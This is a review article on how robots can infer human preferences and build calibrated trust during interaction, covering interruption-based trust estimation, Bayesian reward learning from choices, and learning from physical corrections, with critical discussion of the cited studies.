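# Learning trustworthy robot behaviour by inferring human preferences during interaction

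## Trust, trustworthiness and preference

A robot that works with people can usually do the same job in several ways, and people often disagree about which is best. Research on preference inference in human-robot interaction studies how a robot can work out what a particular person wants from their reactions, such as a correction, a choice between two options or an order to stop, and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Much of this research aims to build trust, because people are more likely to use machines they trust.

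A programmer cannot settle the right behaviour for a robot in advance, because operators differ in what they trust. *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014) illustrates this with two operators who send the same robot vehicle across a city. One judges it by how quickly it arrives and does not mind how close it passes to obstacles, while the other would rather wait longer and have it stay well clear of them. Driving that raises the first operator's trust therefore lowers the second's. People's standards may also vary with the task and shift over time.

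### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See wrote this definition for automation of all kinds, and robot researchers often borrow it. Earlier authors had used the word to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See put these in a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude here, and reliance, which means acting on what the machine does or recommends, is the behaviour.

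Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, preferred to describe trust as a belief that the other party will act in a way that reduces the risk one has taken. They chose the word "belief" because a computer can represent a belief and use it to calculate probabilities. This wording is more convenient for a robot that has to estimate trust, but the choice matters little as long as trust is kept separate from the behaviour it leads to.

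A robot is trustworthy if it is actually fit for people to rely on, whether or not anyone trusts it. Floyd and colleagues use the word more loosely, for behaviour that an operator would consider trustworthy.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on, and presumably trusted, a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost their potential benefits. Lee and See, who report both cases, add that an operator may trust a machine but still do the work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. A person who sees no alternative may follow a robot without trusting it, and Wagner and colleagues point out that an onlooker can easily mistake this for trust.

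Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds the robot's abilities, and undertrust falls short of them. Calibrated trust can be low. If a clumsy robot is untrustworthy, an operator who expects it to hit traffic cones and keeps a hand on the stop button has calibrated trust. Trust can also be more or less specific. One operator may trust the robot on open roads but not in narrow alleys, while another trusts it equally in both. If the robot is less capable in alleys, the second operator's trust will be miscalibrated in at least one of the two settings.

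Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether that fits what the user wants). A passenger may be sure that a self-driving car can handle any junction and still doubt that it gives her safety enough weight against arriving on time. Preference inference deals mainly with the second doubt, because it changes the robot's goals rather than its ability to carry them out. Trust of this kind may last better, since Lee and See cite work in which trust based on an understanding of motives was less fragile than trust based on reliability alone, although that work studied close relationships between people.

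### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is a ranking of options, such as one route over another, based on what a person is trying to do. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) place preferences below goals, which are concrete ends within a task, and below values, which are the lasting principles behind the goals. They give the example of a digital assistant whose user has always refused students' requests for thesis extensions. When a student asks for one after a family emergency, the assistant sends a polite refusal because it has a record of the user's past choices but not the reasons for them, although this time the user would have agreed.

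To plan with preferences, a robot needs them as numbers. A reward function is a formula that gives each outcome a score, and the robot looks for the actions with the highest expected score. For the drive across the city, a simple one with two features is

R = (w_c × c) − (w_t × t)

where t is the journey time in minutes and c is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot and any obstacle on the way. The reward weights w_t and w_c set how much each feature counts. Say the direct route takes 4 minutes and passes within 0.2 metres of a parked car, while a detour takes 7 minutes and leaves 1.5 metres. With both weights at 1, the direct route scores −3.8 and the detour −5.5, so the robot drives straight there. With w_c raised to 4, the scores become −3.2 and −1, and the detour wins. A single number separates the two operators.

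By the same arithmetic, a single choice gives the robot little information about the weights. The ranking flips when the clearance weight is about 2.3 times the time weight, because 1.3 extra metres then exactly offset three extra minutes. If an operator picks the detour, and picks carefully, the robot learns only that the ratio is above 2.3. It could be 3 or 300, and the robot needs choices between other routes to narrow it down. Doubling both weights would not change any ranking.

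A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation. The robot derives its policy from the reward function, and the same weights can lead to quite different driving on an empty street and a crowded one.

Most of the methods run in a loop. The robot starts with an estimate of the weights and acts on it. The person reacts by taking over the steering, choosing between two proposed routes, answering a question, or letting the robot carry on. The robot computes which weights would make that reaction likely and shifts its estimate towards them. Some robots also estimate the person's trust, and Floyd and colleagues' robot treats each interruption as a sign that trust is falling. The robot then acts on its new estimates, and the loop repeats.

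### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so no sensor can measure it directly. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) still lists how to measure trust among the open questions for social robots, along with whether robots should monitor people's trust at all.

Trust in machines is usually measured with a questionnaire. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir applied accounts of trust between people to machines, and experimenters still use questions based on her work, in which people rate qualities such as predictability and dependability. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the underlying theory as a series of stages, in which the operator first forms a mental model good enough to understand and predict the system, and the system's ability to do its tasks correctly begins to affect trust after that. Jian and colleagues (2000) developed a scale from data instead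 of theory, with separate factors for trust and distrust. A score on one questionnaire therefore does not translate directly into a score on another.

Researchers also tend to give questionnaires at the end of an interaction. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) argue that these surveys miss changes in trust during the interaction and may not reflect what people did. For example, a robot that alarms its operator in the second minute and behaves well for the next ten gets a single score for the whole interaction.

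Participants can report changes in trust with little effort by moving a single slider after each trial, but the slider does not record the reasons for those changes. An operator who thinks the robot is incompetent and one who merely finds it too slow may lower the slider by the same amount, and a robot learning preferences needs to distinguish between the two.

An experimenter can count how often people accept the robot's advice or take control from it. These counts look more objective, but they measure reliance rather than trust. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the correlation between people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it, and found that it was quite low on average. Lee and See had already identified some factors that interfere with this relationship, including workload and the operator's self-confidence. For example,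 a good driver may take the wheel from a robot she trusts because she trusts herself more.

Campagna and colleagues tried finer signals in an experiment where a robot arm helped an operator mix chemicals. A motion-capture system tracked the operator's movements, which the researchers used to estimate where the operator was looking and how quickly they responded. After each movement of the arm, the operator chose whether that movement or the best one so far better promoted trust. The best model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from the tracking data and the arm's motion. This is a good result for predicting choices, but the researchers acknowledge that the choices do not measure absolute trust, since an operator can prefer one of two movements and trust neither. The signals are also ambiguous, since some research links moving about more to discomfort with the robot, while other research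 finds that people who lack confidence in a robot freeze.

### A scale for perceived value alignment

A person can trust a system to do its task and still find that it pursues results they would not endorse. In October 2026, Hegemann and colleagues released a questionnaire aimed at this gap. They recruited 673 people in the United States and Britain, retained 601 (the abstract gives 607), and analysed 518 responses after screening out careless answers. Each participant saw one of six scenarios and rated 106 statements about the system in it. The systems were a self-driving car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel chatbot, a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas, and a care robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the will of the person in its care.

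The final scale, checked on a second sample, has 13 statements in two groups. Eight concern value understanding, for example whether the system "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five concern value manifestation, or whether the system's actions matched what the person wanted. Among 225 people who also filled in an established trust questionnaire, total trust correlated at 0.60 with understanding and 0.64 with manifestation. Trust accounts for roughly 35 to 40% of the variation in each, a large overlap that still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

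The scale is useful to anyone building a robot that learns preferences because it scores manifestation and understanding separately. When some viewers watched a self-driving car make a risky left turn and others watched it wait for a safe gap, their manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations and their understanding scores by only 0.24. People can object to what a car did while being much less sure that it failed to understand what they cared about. A trust slider would record both objections as a single drop in trust.

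It is unclear how real the split is. All five manifestation statements are worded negatively and all eight understanding statements positively, so part of the difference may come from how people answer negative statements. Two standard statistical criteria also pointed to six or eight factors, but the researchers chose two based on the shape of a plot. Participants watched or read about systems but never worked with one. Like a trust questionnaire, the scale measures people's impressions, and Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to score well on it may only give users the impression that it understands them.

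### What raises and lowers trust in robots

Researchers have used several meta-analyses to look for the factors that drive trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found only 10 papers with usable correlations and 11 with usable experiments. The robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, had the strongest association with trust, at a correlation of 0.34. The correlations for characteristics of the person (0.09) and the environment (0.11) were not significantly different from zero. With so few studies, this was weak evidence that people's characteristics do not matter, and the update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), found significant factors in all three categories (human, robot and context).

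The newest of these analyses, *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), covers 21 studies, none later than mid-2020, and sorts them by what the person stood to lose. Overall, the features that experimenters varied raised trust by 0.33 standard deviations after the researchers removed four outliers. The only category with a significant effect of its own (0.49) was situations in which people must rely on a robot for a task without knowing how competent it is. Requests for personal information, games with money at stake and work close to a large robot all had smaller effects that might be zero.

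McKenna and colleagues conclude that robot builders should work on performance where users are unsure of it. That fits the 2011 result, but their own data support it only weakly. A direct test found no reliable difference between the four categories (p = 0.53). The studies in the leading category also varied the robot's gaze, voice and remarks, which have little to do with competence.

None of the three analyses was designed to test whether personalisation helps. That depends on whether the same behaviour affects people differently, as it does with the two operators in the city, and an average over everyone hides these differences. Two of the comparisons that McKenna and colleagues collected come close to testing it. In one, with 24 participants, a learning algorithm earned 3.03 standard deviations more trust than one that did not learn, a difference so large that the researchers excluded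 it as an outlier. In the other, with 48 participants, a robot that asked people about their restaurant preferences earned 0.11 standard deviations more trust than one that did not ask.

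## Learning from interruptions

The easiest evidence to collect about a person's preferences is whether they let the robot finish its task. An operator on a search-and-rescue mission may have no time for a trust questionnaire, but she can still tell the robot to stop. Floyd and colleagues designed a robot vehicle that adapts to its operator using little more than a running count of these interruptions. They call this count an inverse trust estimate. Earlier computer science research on trust mostly concerned software that decides how much to trust other agents, whereas this robot estimates how much its operator trusts it.

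### How the robot keeps score

An interruption occurs when the operator tells the robot to stop what it is doing and gives it a new command. Each command scores +1 if the robot completes it and −1 if the operator interrupts it. The robot multiplies each score by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

Trust = (w_1 × s_1) + (w_2 × s_2) + … + (w_n × s_n)

Here s_i is the score of the i-th command, w_i is its weight, and n is the number of commands since the robot last changed its behaviour. The total resets to zero after every change, so it covers only the current way of driving. It shows whether trust is probably rising or falling under that behaviour, but does not measure the operator's overall trust.

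The robot compares the total with two thresholds, which Floyd and colleagues set at +5 and −5. If the total reaches +5, the robot classes the behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it for that task. If the total falls to −5, the robot switches to a different behaviour. Between the thresholds, it continues with the current behaviour and keeps counting. The researchers wanted thresholds far enough apart to allow for some fluctuation but close enough for a quick decision.

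Suppose all the weights are 1 and the operator cares about speed. She expects the robot to arrive within 15 seconds and interrupts 95% of the runs that take longer. A behaviour that is always too slow, but never hits anything, changes the total by (0.05 × 1) − (0.95 × 1) = −0.9 points per command on average. The total falls to −5 after about six commands, and the robot drops the behaviour.

The same operator interrupts only 5% of the runs in which the robot hits an obstacle. A fast behaviour that collides on every run therefore gains 0.9 points per command, and the robot classifies it as trustworthy after about six commands, as quickly as it rejected the slow one. The estimate is correct for this operator, who tolerates collisions, but it leaves out the preferences of people who can't interrupt the robot, such as the owner of a parked car it hits.

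Most behaviours will fall between these extremes. If the operator interrupts a fraction r of commands, independently each time, the chance that the total reaches +5 before −5 is

1 / (1 + (r / (1 − r))^5)

For the slow behaviour, with r at 0.95, this is about one in 2.5 million. At an interruption rate of 30% the behaviour passes about 99% of the time, and at 40% it passes 88% of the time, after 19 commands on average. With equal weights, the test mostly checks whether the operator interrupts more than half of the commands. This is lenient, since someone who stops a robot on two runs out of five is hardly satisfied with it. A designer could make the test stricter by giving completed commands less weight than interruptions. If a completed command counted for 0.25, the break-even interruption rate would drop to 20%.

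Floyd and colleagues instead intended the weights to make serious problems count for more. An interruption because the robot was slow would weigh less than one because it had injured somebody. This is sensible, but the designer then decides in advance which complaints matter, and the operator may disagree. If slowness had a weight of 0.2 and completed commands kept a weight of 1, the slow behaviour above would lose only 0.14 points per command. An operator who cares about speed would have to put up with it for about 36 commands instead of six. Floyd and colleagues do not report which weights they used in their simulations.

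### How it searches for a better behaviour

In this method, a behaviour is a list of settings. The simulated vehicle had two settings, speed and obstacle padding (the distance it tries to keep from obstacles). The list could also include the choice of map or route-planning algorithm.

When a behaviour fails, the robot records how long it took to reach −5, assuming that a behaviour that lasted longer was less bad. It then returns to the failed behaviour that lasted longest and changes as few settings as possible to reach a combination it has not tried. If there are several such combinations, it picks one at random. Suppose a speed of 2 metres per second failed after 60 seconds with 0.2 metres of padding and after 85 seconds with 0.6 metres. The robot starts from the second combination and changes either the speed or the padding, but not both.

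A stop command does not include a reason, so the robot cannot determine whether to change its padding or its speed. It may try one padding after another when the operator only wants it to move faster.

The robot also never estimates reward weights. Floyd and colleagues contrast their method with a 2002 proposal by Shapiro and Shachter to adjust an agent's reward function to match its user's interests. Shapiro and Shachter argued that a less skilful agent with the right rewards could serve the user better than a more skilful one without them. A reward function would let a robot score a route it has never driven. Floyd and colleagues' robot ends up with only a pair of settings that one operator accepted on one task, so it has no basis for predicting what she would accept on another.

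### Results with simulated operators

Floyd and colleagues tested the method in a simulated town with houses, people, traffic cones and road barriers. The robot had to drive repeatedly from one place to another. It could choose from 20 speeds between 0.5 and 10 metres per second and 20 paddings between 0.1 and 2 metres, giving 400 combinations. Three short programs acted as operators. All three counted the robot as late after 15 seconds and interrupted it whenever it got stuck, but they differed in how they reacted to lateness and collisions. Each operator took part in 500 trials, which began with random settings and ended when the robot reached +5.

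| Simulated operator | Interrupts late runs | Interrupts after a collision | Speeds the robot settled on (m/s) | Paddings the robot settled on (m) | Trials in which the first behaviour passed | Mean number of behaviours tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% | 3.5 to 10 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 64% | 20.3 |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% | 0.5 to 10 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 76% | 2.8 |
| Balanced | 95% | 95% | 3.5 to 10 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 47% | 27.0 |

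As one would expect, the robot never settled on a low speed for the two operators who minded lateness, or on a small padding for the two who minded collisions.

The averages are less impressive. The mean padding was 1.0 metres for all three operators, the same as with random settings, and the mean speed for the speed-focused operator was 6.0 metres per second, compared with 5.3 for random settings. This is because the search stops at the first behaviour that passes. An operator who wants the robot to be as fast as possible could end up with one that drives at 3.5 metres per second because she did not interrupt it often enough to make it try anything faster.

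Some settings failed for reasons that a designer might not have foreseen. With a padding of 0.9 metres, the planned route went through a gap between two objects so narrow that the robot had to slow down and missed the 15-second limit. At 0.8 metres it had enough room to drive through easily, and at 1.0 metres it took a slightly longer but much easier route around. A padding of 2 metres left no possible route. For the safety-focused operator, a padding of 0.4 metres worked at speeds below 5.5 or above 8.5 metres per second, but not in between. These results support testing behaviours on the operator instead of working out the settings from a description of her preferences.

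The testing can take a very long time, though. In 64% of the speed-focused trials, the random starting settings already passed, so the robot did not have to adapt. If the mean over all trials was 20.3 behaviours, the robot must have tried about 55 on average in the remaining 36%. The longest searches, for both the speed-focused and the balanced operator, went through 126 behaviours. Each failed behaviour takes at least five interruptions to rule out, so a search that long involves at least 625 interruptions. The simulated operators never stop using the robot, but Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would be unlikely to keep using one that behaved badly for so long.

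The search is probably slow for these operators because the time to failure contains little information about speed. An operator who interrupts at 15 seconds does so whether the robot would have needed 16 seconds or a minute, so all speeds that are too slow fail after about the same time. The robot therefore cannot distinguish 3 metres per second, which was nearly fast enough, from 0.5, which was far too slow.

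### Reusing earlier searches

*Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2014) reduced the number of behaviours the robot has to try by letting it remember past searches. The robot uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Each stored case lists the behaviours that failed during one search, how long each took to fail, and the behaviour that finally passed. This version also scores −1 when the robot fails at a task, even if nobody interrupts it.

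After a failure, the robot compares its failures so far with those in each stored case. The comparison has three steps:

1. The robot pairs each behaviour that has failed in the current search with the most similar failed behaviour in the stored case.
2. It keeps a pair only if the two behaviours are more than 95% similar, averaged over their settings.
3. It compares how long the two behaviours in each remaining pair lasted, and takes the average of these comparisons as the similarity of the case.

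Behaviours that appear in only one of the two searches do not count. The robot then switches directly to the final behaviour of the most similar case, unless that behaviour has already failed with the current operator. If no case matches, it falls back on the random search.

Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second with 1.5 metres of padding, and the operator interrupts it after 80 seconds. In an earlier search, the same settings led to an interruption after 85 seconds, and the robot ended up at 6 metres per second. The two interruptions closely match, so the robot now tries 6 metres per second. A safety-focused operator would rarely interrupt such a slow and careful robot, so the interruption suggests what kind of operator is in charge.

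With this memory, the mean number of behaviours tried fell from 20.3 to 1.6 for the speed-focused operator, from 2.8 to 1.3 for the safety-focused one, and from 27.0 to 1.8 for the balanced one. When the researchers picked one of the three operators at random for each trial, without telling the robot which, the mean fell from 14.6 to 1.6. The robot settled on much the same ranges of settings as before, so the memory helped it find an acceptable behaviour sooner but not a better one.

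These figures are averages over 500 trials, and the robot started each experiment with no cases. It stored a new case only when it had needed the random search, which happened 24 times with the speed-focused operator, 18 times with the safety-focused one and 33 times with the balanced one. Those searches were about as long as they had been without the memory. Over 500 trials they make little difference to the mean, but a real robot might have only five operators, and the first would have to wait through the random search. Floyd and colleagues suggest supplying the robot with some cases in advance. They also expect the problem to grow with the number of settings, since ten settings with 20 values each would give about ten trillion combinations.

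The simulation also made the memory look more useful than it might be in practice. It had only three kinds of operator, and each new operator behaved exactly like one the robot had met before or would soon meet again. People may differ in more ways than this, and Floyd and colleagues point out that an operator who usually wants speed would probably prefer caution if the robot were carrying hazardous material. The original robot stops evaluating a behaviour once it has reached +5, so it would miss such a change.

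### Learning from what operators say

A robot that knew why the operator had stopped it could search much more efficiently. If she interrupts it very close to an obstacle, for example, it should probably change the padding before the speed. Floyd and colleagues suggested looking for links of this kind, and later built a version that also uses the operator's explicit feedback.

Feedback is hard to use because a busy operator may give it only occasionally or never, and two operators may describe the same fault in different words. An operator who complains that the robot is "dawdling" and one who calls it "sluggish" may both want it to move faster. The later robot therefore learns a model of feedback from experience, again by storing cases, and uses the model to guide its next change of behaviour. In simulation, the model improved the robot's adaptation.

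In *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation*, Floyd and Aha (2016) reused feedback from two simulated operators so that the robot could explain why it had changed its behaviour. One operator wanted speed, and the other cared about detecting threats. The feedback was unusually good because the operators gave it every time.

### Do people interrupt robots they distrust?

Floyd and Aha (2017) extended the work on explanations but still evaluated it in simulation, and no test with human operators appears to have followed. This is a serious gap, because the researchers programmed the simulated operators to interrupt for exactly the reasons that the method assumes. The simulations are good evidence that the search can find settings such an operator will accept, but they cannot show that people's interruptions reveal their trust. The method also assumes that interruptions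 for other reasons, such as a change of goal, are rare, and that the operator trusts the robot too little, never too much.

For evidence from people, Floyd and colleagues rely on *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, a 2012 study in which Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues looked for signs of falling trust that a robot could observe by itself. They used data from an experiment in which participants steered a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. The robot could drive autonomously or share control with the participant, and its autonomous driving became unreliable at certain points on the course. After each wrong turn, an audio message told the participant the number of mistakes so far.

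Floyd and colleagues describe the resulting measure as a count of how often the operator warns the robot or takes control, and they report that it agrees closely with trust surveys. The original study gives weaker support. Its participants received the warnings rather than giving them. Those who heard more warnings before switching modes reported less trust afterwards, but the correlation was only −0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation. The correlation also covered only participants who had switched in response to a warning, and only 39 of the 400 switches followed one.

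Kaniarasu and colleagues also found that participants who heard more warnings spent more of their time in full autonomy, with a correlation of 0.42, even though they trusted the robot less. This result is more worrying for a robot that treats a lack of interruptions as approval. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that, when things kept going wrong, people could not separate the robot's failures from their own and chose whichever mode was easier. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) ran the original experiment and likewise found, in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, although drops in reliability did affect it.

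*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also supports the method's main assumption, presenting a model, learned from human data, in which people intervene less as their trust rises. However, a supervisor can only interrupt what she notices. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people supervise a robot collecting objects while tracking targets in a separate task. The supervisors could rely on the robot or interrupt it, and the researchers modelled their engagement as well as their trust. Floyd and colleagues' robot does not distinguish between the two, so if it hits a traffic cone while its operator is looking at another screen, it still adds a point to its trust estimate.

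Researchers who use interruptions to measure trust often collect other evidence too. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022) describes a planned study in which participants press a red stop button if the robot seems unsafe, if they feel uncomfortable, or if they expect it to fail. The researchers planned to record how long each participant watched before pressing the button. Because a press doesn't show which reason prompted it, they also planned to ask after every trial how much the participant trusted the robot to act safely and, separately, whether the participant believed it would complete the task.

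### A related method tested with people

In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) worked with human supervisors to test a different way of learning from interventions. Xu's robots follow visual boundaries such as coastlines and road edges. When the supervisor thinks a robot is going wrong, she takes over the steering for a while and then hands it back. This gives the robot much more information than a stop command, because it can see what she did instead.

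While the supervisor steers, the robot keeps several guesses at the right settings for its controller. It adjusts each guess until the controller, given the same camera images, would have steered much as she did over the last few moments. The robot also keeps a long-term record of how well each guess has imitated her, so that a brief twitch of the controls does not have too much influence. It then moves its actual settings gradually towards the guess with the best record. The supervisor does not need to know what any of the settings mean.

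Xu ran controlled experiments with a simulated drone and field trials with a wheeled robot and a self-driving vehicle, and reported gains in the human-robot team's efficiency, which covers the robot's performance and the supervisor's workload and satisfaction. Xu also went further than Floyd and colleagues by estimating trust from moment to moment and having the robot react when trust falls.

The method for adjusting settings still depends on the supervisor paying constant attention and stepping in whenever the robot does badly. It also treats every takeover as a sign that the current settings are wrong. Xu relaxes this second assumption in the later work on trust. Supervisors also take over when they see conditions getting worse, before the robot has made a mistake, and some take over because they like to drive.

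## Learning from corrections and comparisons

After a stop command, the robot has to guess what went wrong. If the operator instead pushes the robot's arm lower, or picks one of two routes, the robot can compare what she chose with what she rejected and infer which reward weights would explain her choice. It can then use those weights to score movements that nobody has tried yet.

### The noisy-choice model

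People do not always choose the option that suits them best. They misjudge distances, get distracted, or hardly care about the difference. Most methods that learn reward weights allow for this with a noisy-choice model, in which people usually pick the option with the higher reward but make more mistakes when the rewards are close:

P(a | w) = exp(β × R(a, w)) / (exp(β × R(b_1, w)) + … + exp(β × R(b_n, w)))

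Here w is a set of reward weights, a is the option the person chose, and b_1 to b_n are all the available options, including a. R(a, w) is the reward of a under those weights, exp is the exponential function, and P(a | w) is the probability that someone with weights w would choose a. An option can be a path, an answer to a question, or the decision to accept a piece of advice. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people pick the better option. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best option when β is large.

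The robot does not know w, so it keeps a probability for every set of weights it considers possible. After each choice, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(w | a) = P(a | w) × P(w) / P(a)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to those weights before the choice, and P(w | a) is the probability afterwards. P(a) is the sum of P(a | w) × P(w) over all the sets of weights. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and these become the prior for the next choice. Researchers call this Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to rewards.

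With only two options, A and B, the first formula reduces to

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A, w) − R(B, w))))

so only the difference between the rewards matters. Say that a robot arm can reach past someone in two ways. Motion A takes 5 seconds and keeps 2 decimetres (20 centimetres) away from her, while motion B takes 7 seconds and keeps 4 decimetres away. The robot considers two kinds of people equally likely. A hurried person's reward is minus the number of seconds, which gives −5 for A and −7 for B. A cautious person adds 2 points for every decimetre, which gives −1 for A and +1 for B.

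With β at 1, a cautious person picks B 88% of the time and a hurried person picks it 12% of the time. If the person picks B, the probability that she is cautious therefore rises from 50% to

(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 88%

If she picks B again when the robot repeats the question, the probability rises to 98%, but if she picks A, it goes back to 50%. These figures depend on β. If β were 0.5, her first choice of B would have raised the probability only to 73%.

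β also has an awkward relationship with the weights. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but in this model it makes mistakes rarer, exactly as doubling β would. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones. A designer has to fix either β or the overall size of the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, ran simulations with β at 1 and gave every simulated person weights of the same overall size, though they note that a robot could also learn β.

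### Learning from a push

A robot arm that works near people usually yields when someone pushes it, like a spring, and then returns to its original path. If it carries a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep holding it down until it finishes. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that such a push is usually deliberate and shows that the robot's reward function is wrong. Their robot learns from the push and changes the rest of the movement in four steps:

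1. It plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes the arm, it bends the planned path smoothly around the point of contact and keeps both ends fixed. It assumes that the person wanted this corrected path.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and shifts the weights according to the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The update rule in the third step is

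w_new = w_old + α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

where Φ is the list of feature totals along a path and α is a positive number that sets how far one push moves the weights. The plus sign applies to a reward, which the robot tries to maximise. If the corrected path has more of some feature than the plan, the weight of that feature goes up. For a cost, which a robot tries to minimise, the sign would be reversed.

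The definition of the feature matters too. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the longer account of the method, gives an example in which a push towards the table increases the weight on "distance-to-table". That is correct only if the feature's value increases as the mug gets closer to the table.

For example, suppose the rule uses two features, the mug's height above the table and its distance from the person, both scaled from 0 to 1. Both weights start at 0, and α is 1. The planned path has a height of 0.8 and a distance of 0.6. The person pushes the mug down but also pulls it slightly towards herself, so the corrected path has 0.5 for both. The weight on height becomes 0 + (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3, and the weight on distance becomes 0 + (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.1. Greater height now lowers the reward, so the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the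 movement, even above a second table it has not reached yet.

The robot has also wrongly learned that the person wants the mug closer to her. Losey and colleagues fix this by updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on height still becomes −0.3 and the weight on distance stays at 0. In their tests, a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards her body by accident had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when it updated every weight. With a simulated person who pushed accurately, the two versions performed equally well. The fix can still fail if the accidental change is larger than the intended one, or if the feature the person cares about is missing from the list.

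The rule comes from the noisy-choice model. The options are all the paths the arm could take, and the person is more likely to choose one with a high reward, less a penalty for the effort of pushing the arm far from its plan. Updating a probability for every set of weights would take too long while someone is holding the arm, so the robot keeps only the most probable set. After some approximations, this is the set that maximises

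w · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)) − |w − w_0|² / (2α)

where w_0 is the set of weights the robot started with, the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding up the results, and |w − w_0|² is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The first part is larger for weights that make the corrected path better than the plan, and the second part penalises weights far from the starting point. The maximum lies at w_0 plus α times the feature difference, which is the update rule. α therefore expresses how unsure the robot is of its initial weights, and a less certain robot learns more from each push.

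The shortcut seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a small simulated task where the person followed the noisy-choice model, Losey and colleagues measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not behaving as the person wanted. The normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with a fuller calculation. However, the shortcut doesn't track how uncertain the robot's estimate is, so a tenth push moves the weights as much as the first would, even if the previous nine all agreed.

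Bajcsy and colleagues compared their learning robot with the springy robot in an experiment with 10 people, all with technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup and began each task with the wrong reward function, so that it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants used less time and force to correct the learning robot, and its paths were closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.1 for understanding how they wanted the task done, compared with 1.7 for the springy robot.

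However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They scored it 4.7 for how easy its response was to anticipate, and the other robot 4.9. One participant thought that a hard push made the robot "fall into another mode". This matters because predictability is one of the qualities covered by trust questionnaires. The experiment did not measure trust itself. It also did not test whether the robot could learn people's own preferences, because the researchers chose the desired path and showed it to the participants beforehand.

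In a study from *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (van der Spaa, 2024), participants did choose their own preferences. The robot moved an object around an obstacle and learned each person's preferred path and speed from very few physical corrections. Bajcsy and colleagues' method could not handle preferences about timing. Van der Spaa's robot optimises the path first and then the speed along it, so people can demonstrate the two together or separately. Participants felt that the robot understood both preferences and applied them well in new situations.

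Van der Spaa also built a controller that makes the arm gradually go limp while it detects that the person disagrees with its movement. Users differed on how quickly the arm should go limp, so how a robot responds to corrections is also a matter of preference. In another of van der Spaa's experiments, novice users carried an object together with a robot that had to infer both where they wanted to go and how they liked to work. A robot that does not infer the destination may mistake a change of destination for a change of preference. The users trusted the robot more than a baseline robot that did not learn.

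Other work has widened what counts as a correction. The update rule treats each push as separate evidence, although someone may push the arm down and then sideways as parts of one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets a series of pushes together. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes to the robot's surroundings as corrections. Moving the laptop out of the way might reveal as much about the person's preferences as pushing the arm around it.

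### Choosing which question to ask

A robot that waits for corrections learns only when it makes a mistake near someone who can reach it. It can instead show a person two motions and ask which one she prefers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) for tasks where people find it hard to demonstrate a good motion or give one a numerical score. For example, guiding an arm with many joints is difficult, but most people can say which of two movements they prefer.

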